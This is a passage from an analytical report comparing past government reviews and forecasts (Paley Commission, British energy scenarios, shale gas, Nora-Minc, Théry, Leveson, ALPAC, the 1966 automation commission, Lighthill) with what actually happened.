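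*Resource Needs Revisited* (Cooper, 1975) compared the commission's projections with actual consumption in 1972. The commission had said that "1975" was shorthand for some time in the 1970s, and 1972 came before the price panic and recession. The commission expected energy use to grow by 97% from 31.3 quads in 1950, which gives 61.6 quads. Americans used 66.3 quads in 1972, so the relative error was −7%. The table shows some of the energy figures behind that result and figures for a few metals. Its last column compares projected and actual amounts, not growth rates.

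| Material | Projected growth, 1950–75 | Actual growth, 1950–72 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy fuels | 97% | 112% | −7% |
| Petroleum | 109% | 137% | −12% |
| Natural gas | 142% | 282% | −37% |
| Coal | 54% | 6% | +45% |
| Copper | 43% | 31% | +9% |
| Aluminium | 291% | 382% | −19% |
| Magnesium | 1,845% | 473% | +239% |

As in 1979, the projected total was close to the actual figure because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. The average error across 24 minerals was 46%, though a few metals accounted for much of that. Half the projections were within 20% of the actual figures.

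The commission underestimated the growth of the whole economy, and of consumer durables most of all. It expected Americans to have no more than 60 to 75 million telephones in 1975, but they had 116 million by 1972. A richer country should have needed more materials than the commission projected, yet 17 of the 24 projections were too high.

Cooper tested several explanations for the overestimates. If scarcity had pushed up prices and cut demand, the minerals that rose most in price should be the ones the commission overestimated, but this held for only 13 of the 24. Recycling did not explain the overestimates, because less scrap came back than the commission expected for every metal it had projected. A rough calculation suggested that imported manufactures did not explain them either. The government had not headed off the shortage by acting on the report, which gave little encouragement to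 conservation. Cooper concluded that the commission had ignored technical change beyond what people already knew in 1950, and that manufacturers had found ways to make more with less material.

*Resources for Freedom in Retrospect*, written by Hans Landsberg 35 years after the report, was more favorable. It found that energy use had grown by 3.1% a year, against the 3% projected. Landsberg, who also chaired the 1979 panel, was writing for Resources for the Future, which Paley had founded as a result of the commission. On natural gas, he credits the commission with saying that use would at least triple, as it did, whereas Cooper finds an underestimate of more than a third. They chose different end years and drew on different parts of the five-volume report, which is inconsistent and long enough that a sympathetic reader can usually find a more favorable figure.

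Landsberg explains that two mistakes nearly cancelled out in the commission's energy total. It assumed no improvement in energy efficiency, despite praising the scope for it, and it underestimated economic growth. He judged its numbers better than its reasoning. He also lists developments it did not foresee, including the importance of the Persian Gulf and the revolution in electronics. The commission had high hopes for solar power and synthetic fuel from shale, but neither was making much difference by 1975.

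### British scenarios, 1978 to 2002

British energy planners moved from single forecasts to sets of scenarios in the 1980s. *Energy scenario choices*, by Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, compares twelve exercises published between 1978 and 2002 with what happened.

The Department of Energy began the series in 1978 with a consultation paper containing one forecast, which it described as covering "a wide range of possible futures". Outsiders objected. The International Institute for Environment and Development, a research body, built a model of more than 400 uses of energy to argue that the economy could grow without using more energy. Friends of the Earth, the campaign group, went further, describing a radical fall in consumption. The department issued a revised version in 1979 with two levels of economic growth. Friends of the Earth's scenarios, regarded as extreme at the time, came closer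 to eventual energy demand than the department's did.

The bigger failures were in anticipating the causes of change. In the 1980s and 1990s the government privatised the gas and electricity industries, and much of Britain's heavy industry closed or moved abroad. Trutnevyte and colleagues found that none of the exercises from that time explored privatisation and hardly any mentioned industrial decline. Most modellers varied the rate of economic growth and the price of fuel, partly because these are easy to enter into a computer model, but they varied them too little. All the modellers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that fuel prices would stay high, and nobody included a recession.

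Planners also missed the "dash for gas", the rapid building of gas-fired power stations in the 1990s. Engineers already understood the technology, but planners had agreed that gas was too valuable to burn for electricity, so they did not consider it. Trutnevyte and colleagues call this an "unexpected known". In 1982, modellers at the University of Birmingham came close to anticipating it by accident. They ran their model without nuclear power to see what would replace it, and the model substituted gas.

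Two of the twelve exercises count as commissioned reviews. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body of experts despite its name, reported on energy in 2000. It recommended that Britain cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050 and set out four ways to do it, which assumed constant, low or very low energy demand. In 2002 the Performance and Innovation Unit, a team in the Cabinet Office, published *The Energy Review*, with a business-as-usual scenario and four others that varied in how global and how commercial society became. *The Energy Review* was the only one of the twelve to allow for changes in how Britain governs its energy system, though privatisation had already happened by then.

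Both reviews dealt with large questions better than the ordinary official projections did, but they gave readers less to check. The Department of Trade and Industry's 1995 projections assumed growth of between 1.75% and 2.75% a year and oil at either $10 or $20 a barrel, and actual energy demand soon moved outside their range. The Royal Commission did not publish complete energy totals for its scenarios, and there is no way to calculate a relative error for how commercial a society has become.

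The Royal Commission had far more influence than most scenario-writers. The government adopted its 60% target in 2003, and Parliament later replaced it with stricter ones. By contrast, *Reflecting on Scenarios* (McDowall, Trutnevyte and colleagues, 2014) found that none of the civil servants interviewed about Britain's main energy model had read a 2013 scenario report meant for policymakers.

### British scenarios of the 2000s

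The largest comparison is *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Larkin and colleagues, 2025), from the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute. It sets the centre's early scenarios and more than 80 others from the 2000s against the energy system of 2022.

British homes and businesses used 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent (Mtoe) in 2002 and 116 Mtoe in 2022. A forecast of no change would have been 27% too high, and some of the scenarios were higher still. The only scenario close to the actual figure was the centre's own "Red" scenario, which its researchers had built around cutting demand.

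One match among more than 80 scenarios is a poor result, but it is less damning than it sounds, because most of the scenarios gave a figure for 2050 and none for 2022. Gharde and colleagues estimated each 2022 value by drawing a straight line from the scenario's starting point to its 2050 figure. For that line to pass through 116 Mtoe in 2022, a scenario starting at 147 Mtoe has to fall to about 73 Mtoe, half its original level, by 2050. A scenario with a smaller fall by 2050 would have counted as a miss, even if most of that fall came early. Slow economic growth, the pandemic and the movement of factories abroad also lowered the 2022 figure, along with better efficiency.

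The scenarios underestimated some parts of supply and overestimated others. Renewable energy grew more than tenfold between 2002 and 2022, faster than in most scenarios. Most modellers expected power stations to be capturing and burying carbon dioxide on a large scale by 2022, but none was doing so. Every scenario still had coal in 2022, with or without carbon capture, and the country closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. The centre's own scenarios had electricity meeting at least 55% of household energy use by 2022, but the actual share was 24%, so a scenario can match total demand and still be badly wrong about how people heat their homes.

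At a workshop in early 2026, the centre asked ten experts why the scenarios had been inaccurate. Gharde, Mander and colleagues (2026) record their answers in a second report, *Decarbonising the UK Revisited*. One energy modeller said that government departments had commissioned many of the early studies and brought their own framing to them, although participants named the 2002 Energy Review as an exception. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* describes the result as "selective optimism", in which modellers trusted technologies that left the existing economy unchanged and doubted those that did not. It argues that honest uncertainty would have spread the errors more evenly.

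Repeated errors about carbon capture are weaker evidence of institutional bias than they seem. Many of the scenarios came from the same family of cost-minimising models and borrowed each other's assumptions, so one mistaken view would appear dozens of times even without such bias. The participants also disagreed. One thought carbon capture had served mainly to delay regulation, while another thought it had been reasonable to expect it to work, since oil companies had used the components for years. Ten invited experts can suggest causes, but they cannot settle how much each cause mattered.

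### Shale gas

Shale holds gas too tightly for an ordinary well to release it. American drillers learned to drill sideways through the rock and crack it with high-pressure water, which transformed the country's gas supply from about 2007. A few years earlier, the US Energy Secretary had asked for a study of gas up to 2025.

The National Petroleum Council's *Balancing Natural Gas Policy* (2003) projected that North America would "no longer be self-reliant" in gas. According to Baker (2003), in *Arctic gas plus LNG imports could supply 25% of North American demand*, it also expected that prices would not fall back below about $3 per thousand cubic feet. The council is a standing committee that advises the energy secretary on oil and gas. The request for the study asked it to consider new technologies and mentioned "unconventional resources", a category that includes shale, so narrow terms of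 reference cannot excuse these projections. The heads of several large energy companies led the work, and more than 100 people worked on supply alone.

The council's two scenarios were "Reactive Path", in which the government changed little, and "Balanced Future", in which it opened more land to drilling and encouraged efficiency. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, compared both with its own projection in the Annual Energy Outlook's *Natural Gas Markets*. The table adds approximate figures from official statistics for 2024, a year before the target date.

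| Trillion cubic feet of gas | Reactive Path, 2025 | Balanced Future, 2025 | Energy Information Administration, 2025 | Actual, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US production | 20.9 | 20.8 | 24.0 | About 38 |
| Of which unconventional | 7.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 | More than 25 from shale alone |
| US consumption | 27.6 | 26.6 | 31.4 | About 33 |
| Trade in liquefied gas | 3.9 imported | 4.8 imported | 4.8 imported | More than 4 exported |

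The council's error on production was about −45%, and the agency's was −37%. The last row has no meaningful relative error, because the forecasts were for imports and the United States became an exporter, and the formula only works when the forecast and the outcome have the same sign.

The council had evidence for its pessimism. Companies had drilled many more wells between 1999 and 2001 but got only a little more gas. The council's projection also looked sound for years. It projected production of 19.5 trillion cubic feet for 2010, only about 8% below the actual figure of about 21.3 trillion. Readers may therefore act on a review long before they see any sign of a serious mistake.

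But shale was another "unexpected known", since better information was available in 2003. Engineers in Texas had been producing gas commercially from the Barnett Shale since the late 1990s. The Energy Information Administration put unconventional gas resources at 475 trillion cubic feet, about twice the council's 216 to 234. The agency still projected far too little production, so the council missed what most people missed, but it was more pessimistic than a government agency looking at the same market.

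In its 2003 report, the council checked its own earlier work, which few reviewers do. It admitted that its 1999 study had assumed 144 gigawatts of new gas-fired power stations by 2015, when the country was on course for more than 200 by 2005. The study had underestimated demand for gas, and correcting this made a shortage look more likely.

The council's next major study, *Hard Truths* (2007), mostly compared other organisations' projections, so it offers fewer numbers to check against actual figures. It warned of growing risks to conventional oil and gas supplies, just as the shale boom was starting. By 2011 the council was reporting that North America had far more gas than people had thought a few years earlier.

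### Cheap wind and solar power

Reviewers made a different mistake with wind and solar power, which were well known but whose costs they misjudged. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s.

The 2002 Energy Review accurately projected that onshore wind would be among the cheapest sources of electricity by 2020. Its projection that solar power would cost several times as much as wind was inaccurate. In the government's 2022 auction of contracts for low-carbon electricity, solar farms won at about £46 per megawatt-hour and offshore wind farms at about £37, both in 2012 prices. Auction prices differ from costs, but they are close enough to show that the gap had nearly disappeared.

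Other forecasts of the period also missed how far costs would fall. A modeller at the Tyndall workshop recalled that authoritative reports in 2009 still predicted that offshore wind would remain expensive for some time, and said that the models of the period poorly represented how fast costs fall. Manufacturers learn as they produce more, so the price in a given year depends on how much governments and companies have already bought. German, Spanish and Chinese policy did a great deal to make solar panels cheap, so a British review could not have worked out their 2020 price without also forecasting those policies.

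The Stern Review of 2006 allowed for this kind of learning. Nicholas Stern, the economist who led it, estimated that stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere would cost about 1% of global GDP a year by 2050, with a range from a small gain to a cost of about 3.5%. Nobody can check this estimate yet, and perhaps nobody ever will, because it assumes that governments follow a particular path. In 2008 Stern doubled the estimate to about 2% because he had come to favour a stricter limit on emissions, and in 2013 he said he had underestimated the risks of climate change. He has also said that clean technologies became cheap faster than he had expected.

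Cheaper solar power and greater danger both strengthen the review's central claim that acting early costs less than the damage it prevents, so these changes do not cancel out as neatly as the Paley Commission's did. The review got part of its calculation wrong in a way that supports its advice. Wrong technology forecasts do not always lead to bad recommendations, but the council's gas study led companies and officials to plan for imports that the country did not need.

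### Testing scenarios that are not forecasts

Scenario-writers commonly object to being scored against actual figures because they never predicted what would happen. The National Petroleum Council, for example, warned readers not to treat its results as forecasts. If a writer sets out five possible futures, four will not occur even if the work is perfect, so measuring the relative error of each would penalize the writer for doing the job properly.

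McDowall and colleagues accept that a single scenario has not failed just because the outcome differed from it. But people use a set of scenarios to learn how uncertain the future is, so the set fails when the outcome falls outside every scenario in it, as frequently happened in the older British exercises. The council's results can be tested the same way, because it offered them as "indicators of trends and ranges of likely outcomes".

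The width of a range has to count against it, because a wide enough range will almost always include the outcome. A panel that offered one scenario in which energy use collapses and another in which it triples would almost certainly cover the actual figure, but its forecast would be useless to a minister. Schurr's team gave a wide range for 2000, 100 to 140 quads, and the outcome of 99 still fell just below it. The council's two scenarios for gas production in 2025 differed by less than 0.1 trillion cubic feet, and the actual figure was about 17 trillion higher than either.

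The gap was narrow because the council varied government policy between the two scenarios but barely varied what drillers could do. Trutnevyte and colleagues propose testing for this problem by asking whether someone building scenarios for the same period today, knowing what happened, would choose the same uncertain factors as the original writers. For Britain in the 1980s they would not, because ownership of the energy industries mattered more than the exact rate of growth. The test relies heavily on hindsight, so it is fairer to limit it to factors that informed people were discussing at the time. Privatisation qualifies by the mid-1980s, and shale gas probably qualifies in 2003.

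Scenarios that start from a target have to be assessed differently. The Royal Commission described ways of cutting emissions by 60%, and its report is not wrong if a government ignores them. The range of routes it offered can still be checked, as can the claims within each scenario, such as whether carbon capture would be ready when needed. In the commission's scenarios, energy demand stayed level or fell. Actual demand fell, so the commission did better on this point than most later modellers.

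Combining scenarios from several groups covers a wider range of possible futures. Trutnevyte and colleagues found that the exercises on British energy demand gave the widest range when taken together, campaigners' scenarios included, and that this range contained the path demand actually took. They also found a risk that discussion between the groups would narrow the range. When the Department of Energy revised its 1978 paper to take account of its critics, the revised paper covered a much narrower range of futures than the department and its critics had covered between them.

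## Case studies: reviews of the internet and communications

Reviews of communications rarely predict a quantity for a stated year, so judging them means comparing them with what other informed people thought at the time. The first case is France, whose leaders commissioned two reviews of nearly the same subject, published sixteen years apart. The official who ran the country's telephone network during the first review wrote the second.

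### Nora and Minc, 1978

In December 1976 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing asked Simon Nora, a senior inspector at the finance ministry, to advise on how computers would change French society. Nora and a younger colleague, Alain Minc, delivered their report in January 1978. It filled 901 pages, including 126 of main text, according to PATSTEC's *Rapport Nora-Minc*, an entry in a French inventory of scientific heritage. The report became a bestseller and appeared in English as *The Computerization of Society* (1980).

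Nora and Minc argued that computers and telecommunications were merging into a single system, which they named *télématique*. They expected it to spread through society as electricity had, to reach small firms as well as large ones, and to let work and government move out of Paris. They were right about where the technology was heading, but the idea was not especially new. Daniel Bell, the American sociologist who wrote the introduction to the English translation, remarked that much of the discussion of computers would be familiar to American readers. He was more interested in their proposal for a unified national policy, which the United States did not have.

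*The Computerization of Society*, the 1978 Nora-Minc report to the French president, was less accurate about who would control the new system. It warned that IBM would move from making computers to running networks, and it called for a strong public telecommunications authority to counter it. IBM never took over the world's networks, and the internet, which became the dominant network, has no owner. The report also warned that automation might remove up to 30% of jobs in banks and insurance companies within ten years, which did not happen.

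The idea of a network without a central controller was known in France at the time. Since the early 1970s Louis Pouzin's team at a state computing institute had been developing Cyclades, an experimental network that left checking data to the computers connected to it. American engineers drew on Cyclades when they designed the internet. The French telecommunications administration preferred its own network, Transpac, which managed each connection within the network, and the government stopped funding Cyclades at the end of the 1970s.

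Many writers credit Nora and Minc with Minitel, the once-famous French online service. Subscribers used a small screen and keyboard connected to their telephone line to look up numbers, check train times, bank or exchange messages. Cronin (1987), in *Telematics and retribalisation*, called their report in effect a blueprint for reforming the country's infrastructure. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* traces the service to leaders whom Nora and Minc had won over.

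The engineers had started earlier, however. According to *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* (2020), a history of online services, a laboratory in Rennes had already built an interactive system with a full keyboard and demonstrated it at a Berlin trade fair. Gérard Théry, the head of the telecommunications administration, turned his attention to such services in autumn 1977, before Nora and Minc delivered their report. The system still had no obvious route to the public, so Nora and Minc's main contribution was probably political support.

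Publicity also helped reviews gain influence. *Renouvellement de perspective en matière de politique d'informatisation*, an article in a French communications journal, points out that the press gave Nora and Minc enormous coverage, while the later Lemoine report on computerisation went almost unnoticed. That difference in influence is not evidence of which reviewers better anticipated technological change.

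Minitel itself succeeded, though attempts to export it mostly failed. *A Cultural Battle* (Dauncey, 1997) describes its growth from a trial with 55 residents of Saint-Malo in July 1980 to six and a half million terminals and about 25,000 services by the mid-1990s.

### What the prime minister asked Théry

By 1994 American politicians were talking about "information superhighways", and the French prime minister, Édouard Balladur, wanted a plan of his own. On 28 February he wrote to Théry, asking what goals France should set, what its industries could supply, how many jobs were at stake and how the policy should fit with cable television. He asked for first conclusions by 1 June and a final report by 31 July. *Les autoroutes de l'information* (Théry, 1994) includes the letter at the front.

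In his letter to Théry, Balladur did not mention the internet, but he cited Minitel as a reason for France to define its own approach, because it had given the country valuable experience of online services for a mass public. Théry had launched Minitel himself. He ran French telecommunications from 1974 to 1981, when his administration modernised the telephone network and began the Minitel trials.

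The letter therefore pointed Théry towards Minitel, but it did not stop him from considering the internet. Balladur defined information highways loosely, as networks that would carry voice, data and images to the end user. Théry himself narrowed the definition in his introduction to fixed networks made almost entirely of optical fibre, able to carry tens of millions of bits per second in both directions to every home and workplace.

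### What Théry wrote about the internet

Théry's main discussion of the internet is about a page and a half long, under a heading describing it as a forerunner of the information highways. He began favourably, reporting that the internet had spread worldwide at low cost, that it let companies test new products, and that after improvement it might become America's main vehicle for the highways.

He then turned to the internet's weaknesses, writing that its cooperative way of working "is not designed to offer commercial services". It could not carry good-quality voice or images in real time. Strangers could intercept a message as it passed from one network to the next, and congestion could delay messages for hours or lose them. It had no directory, so people found things by word of mouth, and no means of billing beyond subscriptions with a password. Its services earned a twelfth of what Minitel's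 did. He concluded that the internet could not, in the long term, form the world's highway network by itself.

Most of these criticisms were fair in 1994. Email usually travelled unencrypted, and there was no standard way to pay. The US National Science Foundation, which funded the main American backbone, still barred most commercial traffic from it. Théry mistakenly treated faults that people were already working on as permanent. Anyone could add a missing service without asking permission, and in 1995 Netscape added encryption to its web browser that made card payments practical.

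The comparison with Minitel had a similar flaw, because it compared the sizes of the two businesses and ignored their growth. The number of computers on the internet had been roughly doubling every year. A business one-twelfth the size of a rival that has stopped growing would catch up in about 3.6 years if it doubled annually. Minitel had stopped growing. Dauncey reports that in 1994 its annual number of connections failed to rise for the first time.

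Later in the report, Théry attributed the internet's success to a lack of competition, because an American judge had barred the regional telephone companies from offering services like Minitel. He called the internet "a subsidised network, then, meant to fill a gap". If he was right, it should have spread more slowly where people already had Minitel, which fits the early figures. In June 1995, according to Dauncey, France had about 110,000 computers connected, not counting universities and businesses, against 340,000 in Germany and 390,000 in Britain. Growth should also have suffered once the subsidy ended, but it continued after Washington withdrew its funding of the backbone in 1995.

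### The rest of the Théry report

The internet was a small part of Théry's subject, and his other forecasts are a better basis for judging him.

| What Théry expected | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text, sound and pictures would all become digital and travel over the same networks | They did | Hit |
| Ordinary people would use video to express themselves, as only broadcasters then could | Video-sharing sites made this common from the mid-2000s | Hit |
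| ATM, a switching method from France Télécom's laboratory, would be at the heart of the highways | Operators used it for some years, then replaced it with internet technology | False alarm |
| The telephone would evolve into a videophone, with home sales starting after 2000 | Video calls became common, but on computers and mobile phones | Partly right |
| ADSL, which sends data quickly over copper telephone lines, would suit only heavy users of video | ADSL gave most French homes their first fast connection | Miss |
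| Mobile networks would carry only calls and slow data, "probably for a long time" | Mobile internet use was widespread within about fifteen years | Miss, though vaguely dated |
| Every citizen should have fibre by 2015 | About 1.4 million homes subscribed to fibre by the end of that year | A goal, so not scored |

Several of the errors came from Théry's definition of the highways as fibre networks, which forced him to treat ADSL as a dead end and mobile networks as a side issue. A looser definition would have avoided both mistakes. The same view appears in I&T Magazine's *Transeuropean information networks* (1994), a special issue from the European Commission, in which one writer expected telephones to become wireless but multimedia networks to run through cables.

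Du Castel (1995), in *Autoroutes de l'information et société de communication*, objected that Théry had neglected the need to build up stores of multimedia material for firms and the public, and to write laws governing that material. Du Castel thought both would protect European culture and expertise from American and Japanese companies. He barely touched on the prospect that France might choose the wrong network, which is what later readers find strange.

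Théry had little influence. He wanted a first order of four to five million fibre lines as soon as possible, in a programme costing 150 to 200 billion francs over twenty years. France Télécom laid far fewer in the 1990s, and it did not commit to providing internet services until 1996. Dauncey attributes the delay to the company's heavy investment in Minitel and to French distrust of what people called the "American network". Both predated Théry's report, so it would be unfair to blame him for the delay.

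### Two other reports from 1994

European leaders had commissioned their own review in Brussels in December 1993, asking a group that would represent industry, users and consumers to report in time for their Corfu meeting the following June. CORDIS's *Bangemann report*, a notice from the EU's research news service, lists the group's twenty members. Martin Bangemann, the European commissioner for industry, led the group, and most of the others ran large companies such as Siemens, Philips, Olivetti and Telefónica.

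The Bangemann Group's *Europe and the Global Information Society* (May 1994) urged Europe to "put its faith in market mechanisms" and end the telephone monopolies quickly. It briefly discussed the internet, noting that it had some 20 million users and no owner, was too large and fast-growing to ignore, and had poor security. It advised Europeans to follow the internet closely and take a more active part in it. Its ten proposed applications included teleworking, distance learning, road-traffic management and electronic bidding for public contracts, but not household shopping.

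The group had much the same facts about the internet as Théry and reached only slightly more favourable conclusions, but it had more influence. The Commission adopted an action plan that followed its recommendations, as CORDIS's *New action plan for global information society* records, and member states opened their telephone markets in 1998. But Théry's report shows that ministers had already agreed in July 1993 on the 1998 date for telephone services, so at most the group can take credit for speeding up the rest of the programme. Within a few years the Commission had an advisory group studying only the internet, as CORDIS's *Europe's role in the future development of the Internet* reports.

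The US National Research Council published *Realizing the Information Future* in the same month as the Bangemann report. The National Science Foundation funded the study, which initially covered a planned network for research and education. The committee then widened it to communications across the whole country. Leonard Kleinrock, a pioneer of the theory behind data networks, chaired the committee, and David Clark, one of the internet's chief designers, was a member.

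The committee proposed an Open Data Network, built around a simple common service that would move packets of data over any wire, fibre or radio link for any application. The owner of the wires and the writer of the application would not need to know about each other. The network would be open to all users, to all companies offering services, to all companies offering connections, and to technical change. The internet already worked roughly like this, and the committee wanted to extend the principle to everything, with better security and better support for sound and video.

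Théry had specified the cable, the switching method and the leading company. The American committee specified only a common service between the physical networks and their uses, so it did not have to guess whether people would connect by fibre, copper or radio, or what they would do once connected. This is a large part of why its report has aged better. However, the committee was recommending a design and did not claim that companies would adopt it. It worried that telephone and cable companies would instead build closed networks for films and television.

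### Why the three reports differed

The three groups had much of the same basic information. Théry and the Bangemann group both knew how many people used the internet, and all three groups knew that it was insecure and unreliable. The reports came out within a few months of each other, and Théry's was due two months after the other two came out.

The three reviews had been given different tasks. The American committee asked how an existing network should grow, and it saw the internet as evidence of what could work. Bangemann's group had to tell heads of government what to do about infrastructure, and it proposed a policy on markets. Balladur asked Théry for a national strategy that would use French strengths, most obviously Minitel, France Télécom and the country's equipment makers, and Théry saw the internet as a competitor's product.

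Experience had a similar effect, since each author tended to trust the kind of network he had helped to build. The Americans therefore deserve some suspicion as well as credit, because men who had spent their careers on the internet were likely to recommend something like it whether or not it was going to win. If telephone companies had built the world's data networks around ATM, Théry would now look like the one with foresight. Three reports are too few to show how much insiders help or harm reviews in general.

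Théry also had some reason to admire Minitel, which had millions of paying customers when almost nobody made money on the internet. As late as 1998, the OECD's *L'expérience française du Minitel* examined it for lessons about electronic commerce.

### What informed people expected

The best available check on informed opinion comes from Elon University in North Carolina. In 2002 *Forecasting the Internet*, by Book and Frontani, listed 244 predictions printed between 1993 and 1995. Most came from *The New York Times* and *Wired*, then a new magazine for technology enthusiasts, and the rest from other newspapers, news magazines and Nicholas Negroponte's 1995 book *Being Digital*. Book and Frontani based their method on an earlier study of predictions about the telephone.

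Most of the themes were optimistic. Writers expected the internet to transform society, the economy, schools and the professions. They thought commercial opportunities would drive it and that it would offer a first glimpse of a cashless society. They also worried that it would not protect privacy and that its growth would depend on better infrastructure.

Théry's concerns about security and congestion were therefore ordinary. His view of commerce put him among the doubters, a minority whose views take up two headings in the inventory. Some doubters were well informed. In a February 1995 *Newsweek* article, the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who had used the internet for two decades, ridiculed the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over it. Amazon opened its online bookshop that July.

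The inventory is a harsh benchmark for Théry because its sources are American, *Wired* deliberately published enthusiasts, and the period it covers runs well over a year past his deadline. Book and Frontani note that the number of servers grew from 130 in 1993 to 100,000 in 1995, so someone writing at the end of that period knew far more than someone writing in the middle. They sorted the predictions but did not score them. It is fair to say that Théry did worse than the best-informed people of mid-1994 and about as well as much of the telecommunications industry.

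### The Leveson Inquiry, 2011–12

Unlike the reviewers of 1994, Lord Justice Leveson had some grounds for saying that the internet lay outside his subject. David Cameron, then prime minister, appointed him in July 2011 to lead a public inquiry into the British press, after *The Guardian* reported that people working for the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl, Milly Dowler. Leveson's report, published in November 2012, ran to nearly 2,000 pages.

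The Leveson report spends about one page on whether the internet undermined the case for regulating newspapers. Critics seized on this, a little unfairly, since Leveson also heard evidence from Google, Facebook and Twitter and described blogs and social networks elsewhere in the report. But that page contains most of his argument on the question.

Leveson gave two reasons for treating newspapers separately from the internet. First, he called the internet an "ethical vacuum", meaning that, unlike newspapers, it did not claim to follow any standards, and he thought readers did not assume that online material was reliable. Second, he thought a photograph on the front page of a national newspaper did more harm than the same photograph on a website.

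Both descriptions were reasonable in 2012, but regulation designed to last needed them to stay true, and there were already signs that they might not. The *Daily Mail*'s website became the most visited newspaper site in the world while Leveson was taking evidence. The Office for National Statistics found that 55% of British adults were reading newspapers or magazines online in 2013, up from 20% in 2007. The distinction between newspapers and the internet was fading, and social networks were starting to determine which stories people saw.

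The usual defence of Leveson is that he was asked about past conduct, not the future. His terms of reference support much of this. They required him to examine the culture, practices and ethics of the press, its relations with politicians and the police, and the failure to act on earlier warnings. Newspapers had done the hacking while they were the dominant source of news. Nobody asked him to forecast changes in the news business, so his report's omission of the collapse of newspaper advertising is not a forecasting failure.

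The defence is weaker for Leveson's proposals for future regulation, because the same terms asked him to recommend a "new more effective policy and regulatory regime" and to say how the authorities should deal with future concerns about the press, media policy and cross-media ownership. He could not do that well without a view of where people would get their news in ten years. He wanted membership of the new regulator to be open to online publishers, but he did not resolve the harder problem of stories that spread without any publisher who could join.

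Ministers could have included that problem in his terms of reference, but they chose the narrower subject because the scandal was about newspapers. In 2018 the government asked the economist Dame Frances Cairncross how high-quality journalism could survive as readers and advertisers moved online.

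## Case studies: reviews of artificial intelligence and automation

Reviewers of artificial intelligence cannot say, as Leveson could, that the technology lay outside their subject. They have to say what machines will do and roughly when, and they can be wrong about either. Reviewers make an error of direction when they expect the wrong kind of change, as the National Petroleum Council did when it planned for gas imports, and an error of speed when they expect the right change at the wrong time. A government can often correct an error of speed by rescheduling its plans, but after an error of direction it has usually paid for the wrong thing.

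### Machine translation, 1966

During the Cold War, American agencies wanted computers to translate Soviet scientific writing. Over about ten years they spent some $20 million on machine translation and related research, with little usable output. In 1964 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, chaired the seven-member committee, and two of its members had worked on machine translation.

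The committee published *Language and Machines* in November 1966. It looked first at demand and found no shortage of translators. The government's main translation service had about 4,000 under contract and used some 300 in a typical month.

The committee then compared machine translation with human translation. Computer output needed a human editor, and the committee judged the edited version to be slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as ordinary translation. In one test, people reading unedited machine translations of scientific texts were 21% slower and 10% less accurate than people reading human translations. Editing reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

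John Carroll, the committee's psychologist, ran a separate experiment on translation quality. His judges scored each translated sentence from 1 to 9 for how easy it was to understand. They then read the original, or a careful translation of it, and scored how much it told them that they had not already learned, so a low score indicated a good translation. The human and machine translations differed clearly on both scales.

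In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government agencies funding machine translation, saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It advised the agencies to fund better dictionaries, computer aids for human translators and basic research on language. The agencies cut most of their spending on machine translation, and American work in the field shrank to a few groups for more than a decade. The advice about basic research got much less attention.

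The committee's pessimism was common among specialists. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first person to work full-time on machine translation, had argued in 1960 that a computer could not translate well without encyclopaedic knowledge of the world. Yet useful translation software arrived fairly soon. The US Air Force began using a program called Systran in 1970, and the European Commission bought it in 1976. By the late 1970s, a Canadian program was translating weather forecasts into French every day.

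ALPAC judged the machine translation technology of 1966 accurately, but it considered only the needs of American officials, most of whom were reading Russian. Canada and the European institutions, which the committee's brief did not cover, had to publish in several languages, so a rough draft that a person could correct was useful to them.

### Automation and jobs, 1966

A second American report of 1966 dealt with the opposite fear, that machines would soon do too much. In March 1964 a group of activists and academics sent President Johnson *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum arguing that computers and automatic machinery would soon produce almost unlimited goods with hardly any workers. That August, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to assess the pace of technological change and its effect on jobs.

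Howard Bowen, an economist and university president, chaired the 14-member commission. Its members included the head of IBM, the leader of the car workers' union, the economist Robert Solow and Daniel Bell, who later wrote the introduction to the English edition of Nora and Minc's report. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy*, came out in February 1966.

The commission found that output per hour had grown faster since the war, at about 3% a year compared with 2% in earlier decades, but not at a revolutionary rate. It blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand across the economy. If output per worker grows by 3% a year and the workforce by 1.5%, the economy must grow by about 4.5% a year just to keep unemployment steady. The commission compared the unemployed to a queue from which employers hired the most attractive workers first. The number hired depended on demand,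 while technology and education helped determine who stood at the back.

The commission also had a sensible method for looking ahead. One of its background studies found that the time between a discovery and its commercial use had fallen from about 37 years early in the twentieth century to about 14 years after the Second World War. The commission concluded that any technology likely to matter to the economy by 1975 must already be far enough along to identify. It could therefore survey existing products instead of guessing at inventions, though this method works only for about ten years ahead.

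Later events confirmed the commission's view. The number of Americans with jobs rose from about 73 million in 1966 to about 86 million in 1975. Unemployment reached 8.5% in 1975, but this followed an oil shock and a recession, and there had been no leap in automation. The commission did not foresee the slump in productivity growth that began around 1973, which was the opposite of what people had feared.

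*Technology and the American Economy*, the 1966 report of the US National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, had little influence despite its foresight. It proposed a minimum income for every family, 500,000 public jobs and two free years of education after high school. By 1966, tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War had pushed unemployment below 4%, so the problem that had prompted the commission no longer looked urgent. Congress enacted none of these proposals in that form.

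### What Lighthill was asked and what he wrote

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving a growing number of applications for work on artificial intelligence. Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, was pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids and aircraft noise, to review the field. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) says that the council wanted an outsider's view and that Lighthill spent two months reading, talking and writing letters. Lighthill thanks 51 people, including several leading AI researchers of the time.

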